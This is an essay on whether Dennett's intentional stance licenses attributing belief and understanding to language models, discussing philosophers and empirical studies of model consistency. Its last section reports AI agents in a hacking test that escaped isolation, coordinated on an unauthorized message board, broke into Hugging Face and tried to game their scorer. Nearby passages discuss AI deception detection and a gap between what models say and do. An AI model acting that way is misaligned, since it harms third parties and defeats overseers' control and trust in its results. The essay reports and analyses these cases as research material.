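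Mild realism can also dissolve the question in some cases. Suppose Jones and Brown both use a chatbot to review contracts. Jones says that it understands contracts but is careless, while Brown says that it only recognizes standard clauses. If their descriptions predict its behavior equally well, over a long period and with similar effort, a mild realist can say that there is no deeper fact about which of them is right, as Dennett said of the rival interpretations of Ella. But if the chatbot misreads a very unusual clause, and then the next ten unusual clauses, Brown's description predicts better and the question has an answer. For a mild realist, the question dissolves only if the two descriptions are tied in this way, and people have to test the chatbot to find out whether they are.

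Realists can resist this position by accepting that the pattern exists but denying that it is understanding. Dennett's Martians miss something if they ignore the patterns in human behavior, but they might be missing only the outward effects of belief, not belief itself. Showing that a description is short and accurate doesn't settle whether a word like "belief" refers to the pattern or to whatever produces it.

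Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, tries to ease this problem by comparing belief to colour. Physically different surfaces can look the same colour, and one surface can look different when placed beside different colours. Facts like these have led many philosophers to think that colours depend partly on their relation to observers. Curry argues that the beliefs people attribute to one another in everyday life are similarly distinct from the inner states that some cognitive scientists posit as working parts of the mind, and that either can vary without the other. He thinks interpretationism is an attractive account of the everyday attributions as long as nobody confuses them with the inner states.

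Applied to a chatbot, this view would separate the question of whether it has beliefs in the everyday sense from the question of whether anything inside it plays the part that inner beliefs play in people. The answers could differ, since good predictions might show that the chatbot has everyday beliefs while leaving the second question open. This position is easier to defend than the original argument, but it is a large concession to sceptics who were asking about inner states all along, because predictive usefulness settles only the everyday question.

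### From belief to understanding

Step 2 also has a gap. Dennett's method attributes beliefs and desires, and understanding is neither. Someone can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight because it believes that doing so would lose it a rook, without deciding whether the computer understands chess. For the stance to settle whether models understand, attributing understanding has to predict something that attributing individual beliefs does not.

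It does. Saying that someone believes a particular suspect has an alibi predicts a few things, for example that she will look for someone else to arrest. Saying that she understands what an alibi *is* predicts many more:

- She can paraphrase it. Asked to explain the word to a child, she will say something like "proof that you were somewhere else when it happened".
- She can apply it to new cases. If the police accuse a man of hiring a killer by telephone, she will see that his having been in another city that night does not clear him.
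- She can spot misuse. If someone says, "His alibi was that the victim provoked him," she will notice that this is an excuse and not an alibi.

Anyone could list these expectations separately, but the list would never end, because there could always be new cases. "She understands what an alibi is" replaces the list with a few words. Dennett counted the patterns in his pictures of black and white bars as real because they allowed the same kind of shorter description.

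The attribution is also risky, as a useful prediction should be, because it implies that the three abilities will occur together. If a chatbot defines "alibi" perfectly but then accepts provocation as one, "It understands the word" was a bad prediction.

Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. A keen reader of detective stories may handle every ordinary alibi correctly but wrongly think that an alibi clears someone who hired a killer. A defence lawyer will get that case right and also know the rules for presenting an alibi in court. We don't need to decide where understanding begins between the two, because we already know what to expect from someone who understands alibis "well enough for crime fiction".

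Understanding also comes in several kinds. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) argue that it is a mistake to treat it as one thing that a model either has or lacks. They separate structural understanding, which is knowing how words fit together, from referential understanding, which connects words to things. They add social understanding, which is working out what people intend, and perhaps performative understanding, which is the ability to carry out what the words describe. Their example is the word "door". Someone can show that they understand it by using it correctly in sentences or by pointing to a door. But if a person carrying something heavy approaches and calls out "Door!", someone who replies "Yes, it is" understands the noun but not that the person wants the door opened.

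Sahlgren and Carlsson accuse Bender and Koller of committing the singleton fallacy by defining understanding as the recovery of a speaker's intent. A simple program that phones restaurants to book tables may sort what it hears into a short list of intents, such as "offers another time". Sahlgren and Carlsson argue that the definition absurdly implies that this program understands language more fully than a model with near-human scores in reading comprehension. Bender and Koller could answer that choosing a label from a list someone else wrote is not recovering an intent, so I don't think the example refutes them. The "door" example is better because it shows that people already use "understand" for several different achievements.

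These kinds and degrees make it harder to infer understanding from a single performance. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, describe a test in which a child sees that a Smarties box contains a pencil, then has to say what a friend who has not looked inside will expect to find. A correct answer requires the child to keep the friend's false belief apart from her own true one, and people know from their own experience what that involves. They point out that it is much less clear what the test measures in a language model, which might answer from patterns in the wording. Someone who attributes understanding after one correct answer is relying on knowledge of how people produce such answers. For a model, the paraphrases, new cases and misuses each need testing.

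### Competence without comprehension

In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett made the phrase "competence without comprehension" central to his account of how minds evolved. Termites build tall, elaborate mounds, but no termite has a plan of the mound or knows why it has that shape. Dennett compares a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, a rather similar-looking church in Barcelona whose architect, Antoni Gaudí, had drawings, reasons and arguments for what he was doing. Dennett also uses computers as an example, since a calculator can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

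"Competence without comprehension" sounds like a sceptic's summary of language models, and people sometimes use it that way. If a system can have any amount of competence without comprehension, even a perfect conversationalist might comprehend nothing, and step 2 looks hopeless.

Dennett rejected the idea that comprehension has to come first, as the source of all skilled behavior. He thought evolution instead built comprehension out of competences, including the competence to use the others at the right time. He thought the idea that understanding is a separate ingredient on top of these abilities was an illusion, encouraged by the sudden feeling of "getting it."

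When Dennett denies that termites comprehend their mounds, he is pointing to other things they cannot do, such as explain the mound or consider a different design. The same test applies to a chatbot. If it defines "alibi" correctly but cannot tell when the definition applies, it has competence without much comprehension. If it could do everything that people who understand the word can do, Dennett would have no basis for denying that it comprehends.

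Dennett's view therefore allows someone to answer "no" or "only a little" after looking at what a model can do. It also commits him to the claim, which a realist will reject, that no system could have all the competences and still lack comprehension. Sceptics can't rely on the slogan unless they also argue that comprehension is more than competence, and they can't get that argument from Dennett.

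### When the difference makes no difference

Sahlgren and Carlsson give one of the clearest versions of the argument from usefulness. They imagine an android doorman with a model trained on text and images, some ability to recognize intentions, and arms that can open doors and carry parcels. A resident arrives with a stack of heavy boxes and shouts "Door!" The android sees the boxes, classifies the shout as a request for help rather than an attempt to teach it the word, and opens the door. They say it would be strange not to explain this by saying the android understood, even if someone could in theory list every activation in its network.

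They then predict that as systems become more complex, users will have no choice but to take the intentional stance towards them, and that asking whether there is "true" understanding will then be redundant. They seem to mean both that people will know the answer and that the answer won't matter. They say it would be much stranger to claim that the doorman did not understand, which amounts to answering yes. Elsewhere they say that for most practical purposes it will not matter whether a system is a symbol manipulator or a true understander, which leaves the question unanswered.

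Their main reason for thinking it doesn't matter is that if "real" understanding had no effect on behavior, we could ignore it. That is reasonable advice for someone who wants a door opened. But it doesn't establish step 3, since something without effects on behavior might still exist. Many sceptics also think that real understanding does affect behavior. Bender and Koller, for example, expected that their octopus would fail when the bear appeared because it lacked understanding.

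Sahlgren and Carlsson answer that story by giving the octopus more language to learn from. Suppose it had tapped a transatlantic internet cable and read the world's web traffic for twenty years. They ask whether it would really have nothing sensible to say about sticks and bears. They also ask the critics to name something that nobody can do with language without "real" understanding. This is a fair challenge, because any ability a sceptic names can be tested, and a sceptic who can't name one has to explain why the difference between real and apparent understanding matters.

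### The value of saying so

Van Dijk and colleagues draw more heavily on pragmatism, the philosophical tradition that judges ideas by what they let people do. If a man runs towards a bus stop, we say he wants to catch the bus, and we expect him to wave at the driver. Van Dijk and colleagues think that attributing mental states to a language model is likewise justified when it helps people phrase a request, explain an error or judge how far to rely on an answer. Attributing mental states would not help engineers land a rover on Mars, for which they need physics.

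One approach is to ask when it is reasonable for people to attribute understanding to models, instead of whether models have "real" understanding. On this view, the answer depends on the pragmatic value of the attribution, not on whether the system actually has mental states, and it may differ between communities. Scientists want descriptions that fit with other accepted theories and cover a wide range of cases, so they might reasonably refuse to attribute beliefs to a model that its users describe as having them. This is an attempt to dissolve the original question, because neither group has to be wrong.

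The argument depends on the claim that mental states are inaccessible from outside, in people as well as machines. In Searle's Chinese room, for example, the people outside would notice no change if a fluent Chinese speaker replaced the man with the rulebook. On this view, saying that "real" understanding is missing doesn't explain anything.

But the man in the room would notice the change. He doesn't know what the messages mean and his replacement does, which is the difference Searle wanted people to see. More generally, there can be a fact about something even if nobody can observe it. Either it rained on the site of Paris on a particular morning seventy million years ago or it didn't, although nobody will ever know which. Van Dijk and colleagues partly admit this when they say that outsiders cannot access the subjective experience that goes with understanding, and so cannot flatly deny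 that another entity has it. That is a reason to be modest about a further fact, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that no such fact exists.

Some defenders of the argument add that the intentional stance is *indispensable* for language models, because users have no written program to consult and tracing the arithmetic would take far too long. I think this is a good reason to take the stance but a weaker reason to believe that the mental states it attributes are real, since an instrumentalist can also accept that some tools have no substitute. Researchers are also learning to explain what models do by examining their internal workings, and if they succeed, the stance may lose part of its advantage.

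### Setting the question aside

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a vocabulary that avoids the dispute. In a seminar abstract on the Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* page, he calls the models people talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He says a system quasi-believes something if an appropriate way of interpreting its behavior treats it as believing that thing. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers defines only quasi-belief and takes no position on whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

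Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for a script without naming an operating system. It may matter whether the chatbot quasi-believes the script is for Linux or Windows, because that will affect which commands it writes. People can investigate this without arguing about whether the chatbot has a mind.

Chalmers (2025) gives a similar reason for new vocabulary in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He points out that researchers need to know more than which concepts are active in an AI system. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either. A system that represents banks as often refusing loans to a certain group may be recording a fact about the world, or it may have that outcome as a goal. Telling these apart requires something like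 the distinction between belief and desire. Chalmers suggests that "models" and "goals" can do this job with less controversy, since few people think that only a mind can have them. A thermostat, for example, can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal.

Of the three steps, Chalmers makes step 1 true by definition, leaves step 2 open to investigation, and drops step 3. He therefore neither answers nor dissolves the question about real understanding. Quasi-beliefs resemble the "belief-analogues" that Dennett allowed doubters in 1971, before he decided that they were simply beliefs.

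Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks we will eventually have to decide whether a model has quasi-beliefs or actual beliefs. He complains that ELIZA could count as quasi-desiring to know more about the person typing, when the gap between ELIZA and a language model feels to him like more than a matter of degree. Chalmers can reply that the interpretation of ELIZA as curious fails within a few exchanges, while a language model supports vastly more quasi-beliefs about vastly more subjects. If Congdon feels that something else separates the two, quasi-belief can't capture it, because Chalmers designed the term to leave such things out.

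The vocabulary is most useful for showing how much step 3 claims. Even if researchers had settled every question about what a model quasi-believes, quasi-wants and quasi-understands, someone could still ask whether it understands. To dissolve that question, a defender of step 3 has to show that there is nothing left to ask.

### Burundi is south of Rwanda

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) accepts that the intentional stance can be useful but denies that a simple chatbot has beliefs. He considers it harmless to say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, because nobody then asks the phone to try harder. He imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob thinks it's Burundi, but he is often wrong about such things, so she also asks BOT, a question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Shanahan says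 the stance allows Alice to remark that both Bob and BOT knew, but he maintains that BOT "does not properly speaking have beliefs."

He gives separate reasons for the language model and for the whole system around it. For the model, he compares "Burundi" with the word "little", which is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle". Nobody would say that a model that predicts "little" knows *that twinkle twinkle little*, because there is no such thing to know. For the complete system, he thinks it at least makes sense to talk about belief, but that BOT has none. Someone with beliefs can check them against the world and revise them, as Alice does when she looks up Burundi, but BOT cannot.

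This amounts to rejecting step 1, at least for simple systems, since good predictions don't give BOT beliefs. But Shanahan doesn't reject it for the usual realist reasons. In a footnote, he says that when he asks whether something "really" has a property, he is asking whether people would still want to use the word once they knew more about how the thing works. He isn't assuming that there is a deep metaphysical fact to discover.

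Shanahan agrees with the argument's defenders that this is partly a question about which description is useful, but he still answers no. Besides predicting the next reply, a description can help the public and policymakers see what kind of system they are dealing with. He worries that careless use of words like "believes" will mislead people about what these systems are, and a word can be excellent for prediction and still mislead in this way. So even if step 3 were true, predictive usefulness alone would not settle the matter.

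Shanahan's verdict on BOT does not easily apply to the chatbots of 2026. He did not rule out that some systems built on language models could have beliefs, and he thought talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that tested its statements against the world and learned from the results. Many chatbots now search the web, or run their own code and correct it when it fails. They meet more of his conditions than BOT did, although they mostly revise answers within one conversation without permanently learning from the results.

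### A literal yes

Cappelen and Dever (2025) think that whether a model understands is an ordinary question that doesn't need dissolving, and that the answer is yes. They argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They also reject the view that people who say it understands them are speaking loosely or pretending, which is roughly how Shanahan treats Alice's remark.

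Cappelen and Dever reverse the order of Dennett's recipe and start with understanding. They treat it as a simple observation that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers it. They argue that anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and that anything that reliably gives correct answers about a subject knows things about it and therefore believes them. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Someone who accepts that a chatbot answers questions but denies that it knows the answers has to explain why they are reliably correct.

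Cappelen and Dever say that this argument rests on evidence and doesn't depend on any theory of what mental states are. They compare it to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife. He might be innocent, but that possibility alone is no reason to stop suspecting him. Similarly, they can admit that a machine like Blockhead is possible and still hold that a chatbot's conversation is strong evidence of understanding. A sceptic would have to identify a feature that Blockhead lacks, show that nothing can understand without it, and show that chatbots lack it too.

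This differs from step 1. For an interpretationist, having beliefs consists in being successfully interpreted. For Cappelen and Dever, successful interpretation is a sign of something else, as the knife is, and signs can mislead. This commits them, like the sceptics, to a further fact about whether ChatGPT understands, which step 3 denies.

Cappelen and Dever support their observations by arguing that people are extremely good at detecting minds. People almost never mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for an object, and the two would put the success rate well above 99%. They don't think the chatbot ELIZA undermines this claim. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know he was typing to ELIZA complained "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences.

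I don't think people's good record of recognizing minds supports as strong a conclusion about chatbots as its proponents want. Mindless objects such as refrigerators don't talk, and until recently almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person. A detector that responded only to fluent conversation would have had the same excellent record, and it would now detect a mind in every good chatbot, whether or not the chatbot had one. We need to know how often people see minds in fluent machines that have none. The only evidence about that comes from ELIZA and its successors, and the two sides disagree about whether the latest of them have minds.

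## Does treating language models as believers predict what they do?

The argument from predictive usefulness works only if the intentional stance predicts what language models do reliably and in many situations. Everyday experience suggests that it does. Someone who mentions a nut allergy can expect a chatbot to leave almonds out of the recipes it suggests later in the conversation, and thinking "it knows about my allergy" is the quickest way to make that prediction. The blogger Sean Goedecke claims in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that people predict AI systems far more accurately by thinking of them as human-like than as mere statistical machines.

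The recipe is weak evidence, though. People remember such cases because the prediction came true, and a recipe without almonds is also the sort of text that tends to follow a remark about a nut allergy. In a better test, researchers would infer a model's beliefs from some of its answers and use them to predict answers they had held back, so that wrong predictions would count against the attribution.

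Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They treat a belief as a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely someone thinks something is.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model reads the profile of a real patient from a US health survey, with details such as age, sex and smoking, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second domain is Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who among them is a werewolf. The model reads the transcript as one player would have seen it and judges whether a particular other player is a werewolf. In the scientific cases, it reads about a survey experiment and judges which of two groups gave the higher average response.

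For every case, a model answers sixteen prompts. Three ask how likely the unknown fact is: as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between five ranges. The other thirteen ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these leaves the model to decide as it sees fit. The remaining twelve tell it, in three different ways, how sure it needs to be:

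- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Decide on the assumption that missing a sick patient is four times as costly as screening a healthy one.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains four points if the patient is sick and loses one point otherwise.

These instructions are equivalent for someone who cares only about the average result. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet gains 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.2. Smolin and Wilder also used matching sets for thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

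If a model has a belief about the patient, all sixteen answers should depend on it. Smolin and Wilder represent this belief by a single hidden number *z*, which nobody observes directly. Someone has to infer it from the answers, much as a teacher infers how well a pupil knows the material from a set of exam questions. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that the chance of a yes (*a* = 1) follows the equation

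logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The logit stretches probabilities onto a scale without end points, with 0 in the middle at a probability of one half. Each decision has its own α and β. Together they fix the threshold, which is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β also controls how sharply its behavior changes around that point.

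The test depends on the equation's simple form. Smolin and Wilder point out that one real number can in principle encode any behavior. If a system answered every prompt by tossing a coin, someone could still write its answers into the decimal places of *z*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A *z* of 0.1101 would then "predict" the answers yes, yes, no, yes. As with Dennett's lectern, the belief would be invented to fit whatever happened. Smolin and Wilder rule this out by requiring β to be positive, so that a model can only become more likely to screen a patient as it becomes more confident that the patient is sick. They also tie *z* to the probabilities the model reports, so that a *z* of 0.35 means a belief of about 35% rather than a point on an arbitrary scale.

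Loosening these restrictions did not noticeably improve the predictions. Smolin and Wilder tried a version with two hidden numbers, in case the models needed one for how sick the patient seemed and another for a general readiness to say yes. They also tried a version with more flexible curves.

### A worked example

Suppose two models both believe to degree 0.35 that a patient has kidney disease, and the prompt implies a threshold of 0.20 for recommending screening (these figures are invented). Both models should recommend screening.

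The first model is consistent. Its real threshold is the 0.20 in the instruction, and its β is 3. Both sides of the equation equal zero at the threshold, so α = −β · logit(0.20) = 3 × 1.386 ≈ 4.16. Since logit(0.35) ≈ −0.619, the right-hand side is 4.16 − 1.86 = 2.30, or a probability of about 91%.

The second model's β is only 0.5, so its choices are noisy, and its threshold rises to 0.45 when the prompt describes the choice as a bet. Its α is 0.5 × 0.201, or about 0.10, and the right-hand side comes to 0.10 − 0.31 = −0.21, which gives a probability of about 45% that it takes the bet. The model will probably decline a bet that it should take, given its belief.

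It helps to see what would happen if each model believed the risk was only 10%, well below the threshold.

| Chance of saying yes | Belief of 0.10 | Belief of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent model | 8% | 91% |
| Weak model, instruction as a threshold | 40% | 59% |
| Weak model, instruction as a bet | 27% | 45% |

Knowing the consistent model's belief is almost enough to predict what it will do. Knowing the weak model's belief helps much less, because that model fairly often says yes when it should say no, and no when it should say yes. An observer who noticed the weak model's caution about bets could correct for it, but couldn't correct for these errors because they are noise.

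### Stronger models are easier to predict

Smolin and Wilder estimated each model's α and β values from most of the cases and tested their predictions on the rest. For each test case, they inferred the model's belief from its three answers about likelihood and predicted its thirteen decisions. They also predicted the answers about likelihood from the decisions.

They scored the predictions mainly by concordance. Among pairs of patients where a model screened one and not the other, concordance is the share in which the predictions gave the screened patient the higher chance of being screened. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weak models scored much lower, and predictability broadly rose with a model's position on a general index of AI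 capability.

A high score of this kind could come from something simpler than a belief about kidney disease. A system that used only the patient's age and gave bolder answers for older patients would also produce sixteen answers consistent with one another. It would be more like Dennett's basic thermostat, which at most believes that some quantity is too high.

The paper's harder tests bear on this worry. Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation on two phrasings of the instruction and predicted decisions under the third. They also fitted it on two domains and predicted the third, using data about patients and survey experiments to predict votes in Werewolf. To do this, they replaced the separate α and β for each decision with a single pair and took the threshold from the prompt. The predictor's only inputs were then the model's apparent beliefs and its instructions.

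For the most capable models, these predictions ranked yes and no answers almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation. They explained less of it for the unseen Werewolf cases when Smolin and Wilder inferred beliefs only from the answers about likelihood. For weaker models, predictions became much worse when the phrasing or domain was new.

This is the best evidence in the study for the intentional stance. The connection that carried over between domains was the one between how sure a model is, how sure it needs to be, and what it then does. People rely on the same connection when they explain one another's choices. A fixed link between patients' ages and screening decisions would not help predict who gets voted out of a game.

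Asking the best models directly for a probability also worked well. That single number gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other answers together. For weak models, the reported probability predicted much less well.

The study also measured how closely models followed the three equivalent instructions. Of three models compared, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, acted close to the stated thresholds however the prompt expressed them. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B strayed further, and weaker models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder do not call this irrational, because a cautious person might also treat bets differently. But someone who reads a weak model's choice as a direct sign of its belief will sometimes get the belief wrong.

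### One model can reach different beliefs

A model chooses each token partly at random, so its reasoning about the same patient can differ from one run to the next. It might focus on his age, 70, in one run and on his not having diabetes in another.

Smolin and Wilder tested how much this matters with two of the nine models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five separate times after each piece, which gave 750 probabilities per model and domain. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

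Smolin and Wilder also tried to predict a model's decisions from probabilities it had given after a different piece of reasoning about the same case. This worked fairly well, presumably because all the runs share what the model learned in training. Probabilities given after the same reasoning usually predicted the decisions better, and sometimes much better. So to predict what a chatbot will do next, it helps to look at what it has already written in the conversation as well as how the model generally answers. Smolin and Wilder take the result as a reason to distinguish, at least sometimes, a model's beliefs from those of one instance of it.

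Neither of these models was among the strongest in the study. A stronger model might reach the same conclusion more often, or its longer reasoning might give it more chances to reach a different one.

### What the sixteen questions leave out

Every task in the study is a single decision about one yes-or-no fact. A model never has to act on its belief over many steps, find out that it was wrong, and change its plan. Smolin and Wilder name tasks that require this as an important subject for future work. These tasks matter here because people now give language models jobs that take hours, and small inconsistencies could add up.

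The study is also mostly about belief rather than desire, because nearly all the decision prompts tell the model what to care about and how much. Dennett's method requires the predictor to work out what a system wants, which is the harder part when nobody has told the system what to care about.

Smolin and Wilder inferred beliefs from answers, so they also skipped the first part of the recipe, in which the predictor works out what a system *ought* to believe given its situation. A person who uses a chatbot usually does start from its situation, reasoning that it has read the whole contract and so knows the deadline. That inference could be wrong even if the model is perfectly consistent across sixteen prompts, because it could still have missed the deadline on page 40.

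Dennett also requires the stance to do more than succeed. It should predict things that other practical methods would miss, which is how he excluded the lectern. Smolin and Wilder compare their model of belief with more elaborate versions of the same model, but not with a predictor that learns from the same answers without any notion of belief. They argue that such a predictor could not carry over to unseen domains and phrasings. This is plausible, but a direct comparison would have been better evidence.

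The results concern belief, not understanding. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief in the proper sense.

### Models that contradict themselves

Other researchers have found contradictions. Arka Pal and colleagues argue in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) that the confidence language models express does not match how they act. Chacha Chen and colleagues examine in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026) whether the probabilities that models give follow the rules of probability. A model would break those rules if it put the chance that a patient is sick at 30% and the chance that he is not sick at 80%, and no single degree of belief could explain both answers.

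Khurram Yamin and colleagues developed a subtler test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). Suppose a model reports a 20% risk for each of a hundred patients but recommends screening for only fifty of them. If those fifty turn out to be sick far more often than the others, the model must have used information in its decisions that it left out of its reports, so the reported 20% was not the belief it acted on. Smolin and Wilder applied this test to the beliefs they had inferred and found small violations, below 5% on their measure, in highly capable models.

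The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. A contradiction is evidence that a model's beliefs are not perfectly coherent, but people contradict themselves too. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that describes an event as 60% likely but rejects a bet on it at two to one. A person might do the same, and nobody would conclude that he had no opinion about the event. The intentional stance is useful if a model's answers are regular enough for an attributed belief to help predict the next one, and a model can break the rules of probability in predictable ways.

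This defence has a weakness. In the main version of Smolin and Wilder's test, each of the thirteen decisions has its own α and β, which can absorb every quirk in how a model handles a particular phrasing. That makes 26 corrections for each model in each domain. Dennett's test for a real pattern was whether it allowed a shorter description, and the more corrections a description needs, the less the belief contributes to it. The strongest models pass Dennett's test because one α and one β also worked for new phrasings and even new domains. For weak models, an observer has to learn each phrasing separately, so it is doubtful that talk of belief saves any effort.

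The contradictions are therefore a good reason to check a model's stated confidence before treating it as the model's belief. Pal and colleagues published in November 2025, before the GPT-5.6 models in Smolin and Wilder's study, and some of what they found may have become rarer. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest this, at least for short questions, because the gap between a model's stated likelihoods and its decisions was much smaller in the most capable models.

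Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, thinks the gap between what a model says and what it does is still large in systems that do real work. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (2026), he compares the part of an AI that chats and apologizes to the German ambassador to Moscow in 1941, who sincerely passed on Berlin's reassurances until hours before the invasion because nobody had told him about it. If Yudkowsky is right, someone could attribute the correct beliefs to the part that chats and still predict the wrong actions. Smolin and Wilder's experiment could hardly detect this, since in every case the model states its view and makes its decision in a few lines of text.

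### Defining a word and then misusing it

When we say that someone understands the word "alibi", we predict that she can use it correctly as well as define it. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested predictions of this kind on language models in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). One coauthor, Keyon Vafa, equates understanding with having a consistent world model.

In the best-known example from "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models," GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete a short poem in that scheme and chose a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no. It is hard to think of a misunderstanding about rhyme that would lead a person to give all three answers.

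Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they often failed to tell examples from non-examples, write an example or edit a passage so that it became one. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

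Exams work for people because human misunderstandings follow familiar patterns. A pupil who can explain the ABAB rhyme scheme can nearly always use it, so a teacher may ask only for the explanation. If a model can explain a concept and then misuse it in ways no person would, its explanation is much weaker evidence that it can use the concept. This is a more direct problem for the intentional stance than mismatched probabilities. After GPT-4o explained ABAB, it was natural to say that it understood the scheme, but the prediction that it could therefore use the scheme was false.

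A defender of the stance can reply that we should test more than definitions and attribute only as much understanding as the results support. For the rhyme, this might be "It can recognize ABAB and describe it, but can't reliably write it." That is a good prediction, but it is longer than "it understands ABAB", and if every concept needed its own list of exceptions, attributing understanding would no longer be a useful shortcut. Mancoridis and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o, which are now well behind the leading ones, so their figures may not describe models in late 2026. The same method could be used to test whether newer models that can explain a concept are more reliable at using it.

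### When a prompt changes what a model seems to believe

A model's answers may also contradict each other because its belief has changed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, encountered this problem while studying how to detect when an AI system is deceiving people. They define deception as trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. To check a detector, they needed examples that they could confidently label as honest or deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they conclude that researchers do not yet have enough of these examples.

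One obstacle is that a prompt can appear to change a model's beliefs. Suppose a chatbot says in one conversation that a certain medicine is safe to take with alcohol, and in another that it isn't. If the second conversation began with an instruction to frighten customers away from a rival's product, the chatbot may be lying. If it began with a safety notice from the manufacturer, the chatbot is probably saying what it now takes to be true, even if the notice is wrong. The contradiction looks the same in both cases, and only the beliefs and goals we attribute to the chatbot distinguish them.

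People also change their minds when they read a safety notice, but they normally still believe it the next day when talking to someone else, whereas a chatbot usually begins its next conversation without it. The stance may therefore predict a model quite well within a conversation but badly from one conversation to the next, unless the predictor knows what each conversation contains. This makes attributed beliefs less useful for predicting models than for predicting people. It also fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that a model's own earlier reasoning accounts for about half the variation in its answers.

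Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation slightly and seeing what the system does. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining even when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit. A language model that gives wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice also seems to be acting from habit, not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

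In the medicine example, an experimenter could remove the instruction about the rival's product and ask again. If the chatbot goes back to saying that the medicine is safe, it probably believed that all along. These checks don't always give a clear answer. Smith and colleagues think that a current model's beliefs and goals may sometimes be underdetermined, meaning that nothing settles which of two interpretations is right. Dennett said the same about rival interpretations of a person.

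### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. An agent here is a language model that can use a computer and carry out a task over many steps. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an unauthorized shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The episode lasted days and involved a great many decisions, so it was very different from sixteen prompts about a patient.

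Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

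Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* adds that the agents assumed the scorer would examine how they had reached their answers and mark them down for cheating. According to the article, no such check existed, and their answers would have received full marks. If that is right, the agents were acting on a false belief.

Attributing a belief to the agents helps predict what they did here. Someone who knew only the facts about the test might have expected them to stop once they had a method that earned full marks, but could have expected them to go on after also learning what they thought about the scorer. Dennett's rule that a false belief needs a special explanation is easy to satisfy here, because students who have cheated also worry about how their work will be checked.

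The investigators explained the attack after it happened, which weakens the case. They could read what the agents had written, and people are good at finding a motive that fits a series of events. The philosopher Raphaël Millière, co-author of *The Philosophy of Language Models*, defends the intentional reading on the grounds that it yields counterfactuals researchers can check. These are claims about what would have happened if things had been different, and a test can sometimes turn them into ordinary predictions.

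For example, researchers could rerun the same kind of test in a properly closed environment and truthfully tell the agents that the scorer looks only at the final answers. If the agents had cared about being caught, they should lose interest in the scorer. If researchers instead gave them all the correct answers but didn't explain how the scorer works, agents that cared about being caught should keep investigating it, while agents that only wanted the answers would stop. Neither experiment requires deciding whether the agents really believed or wanted anything.

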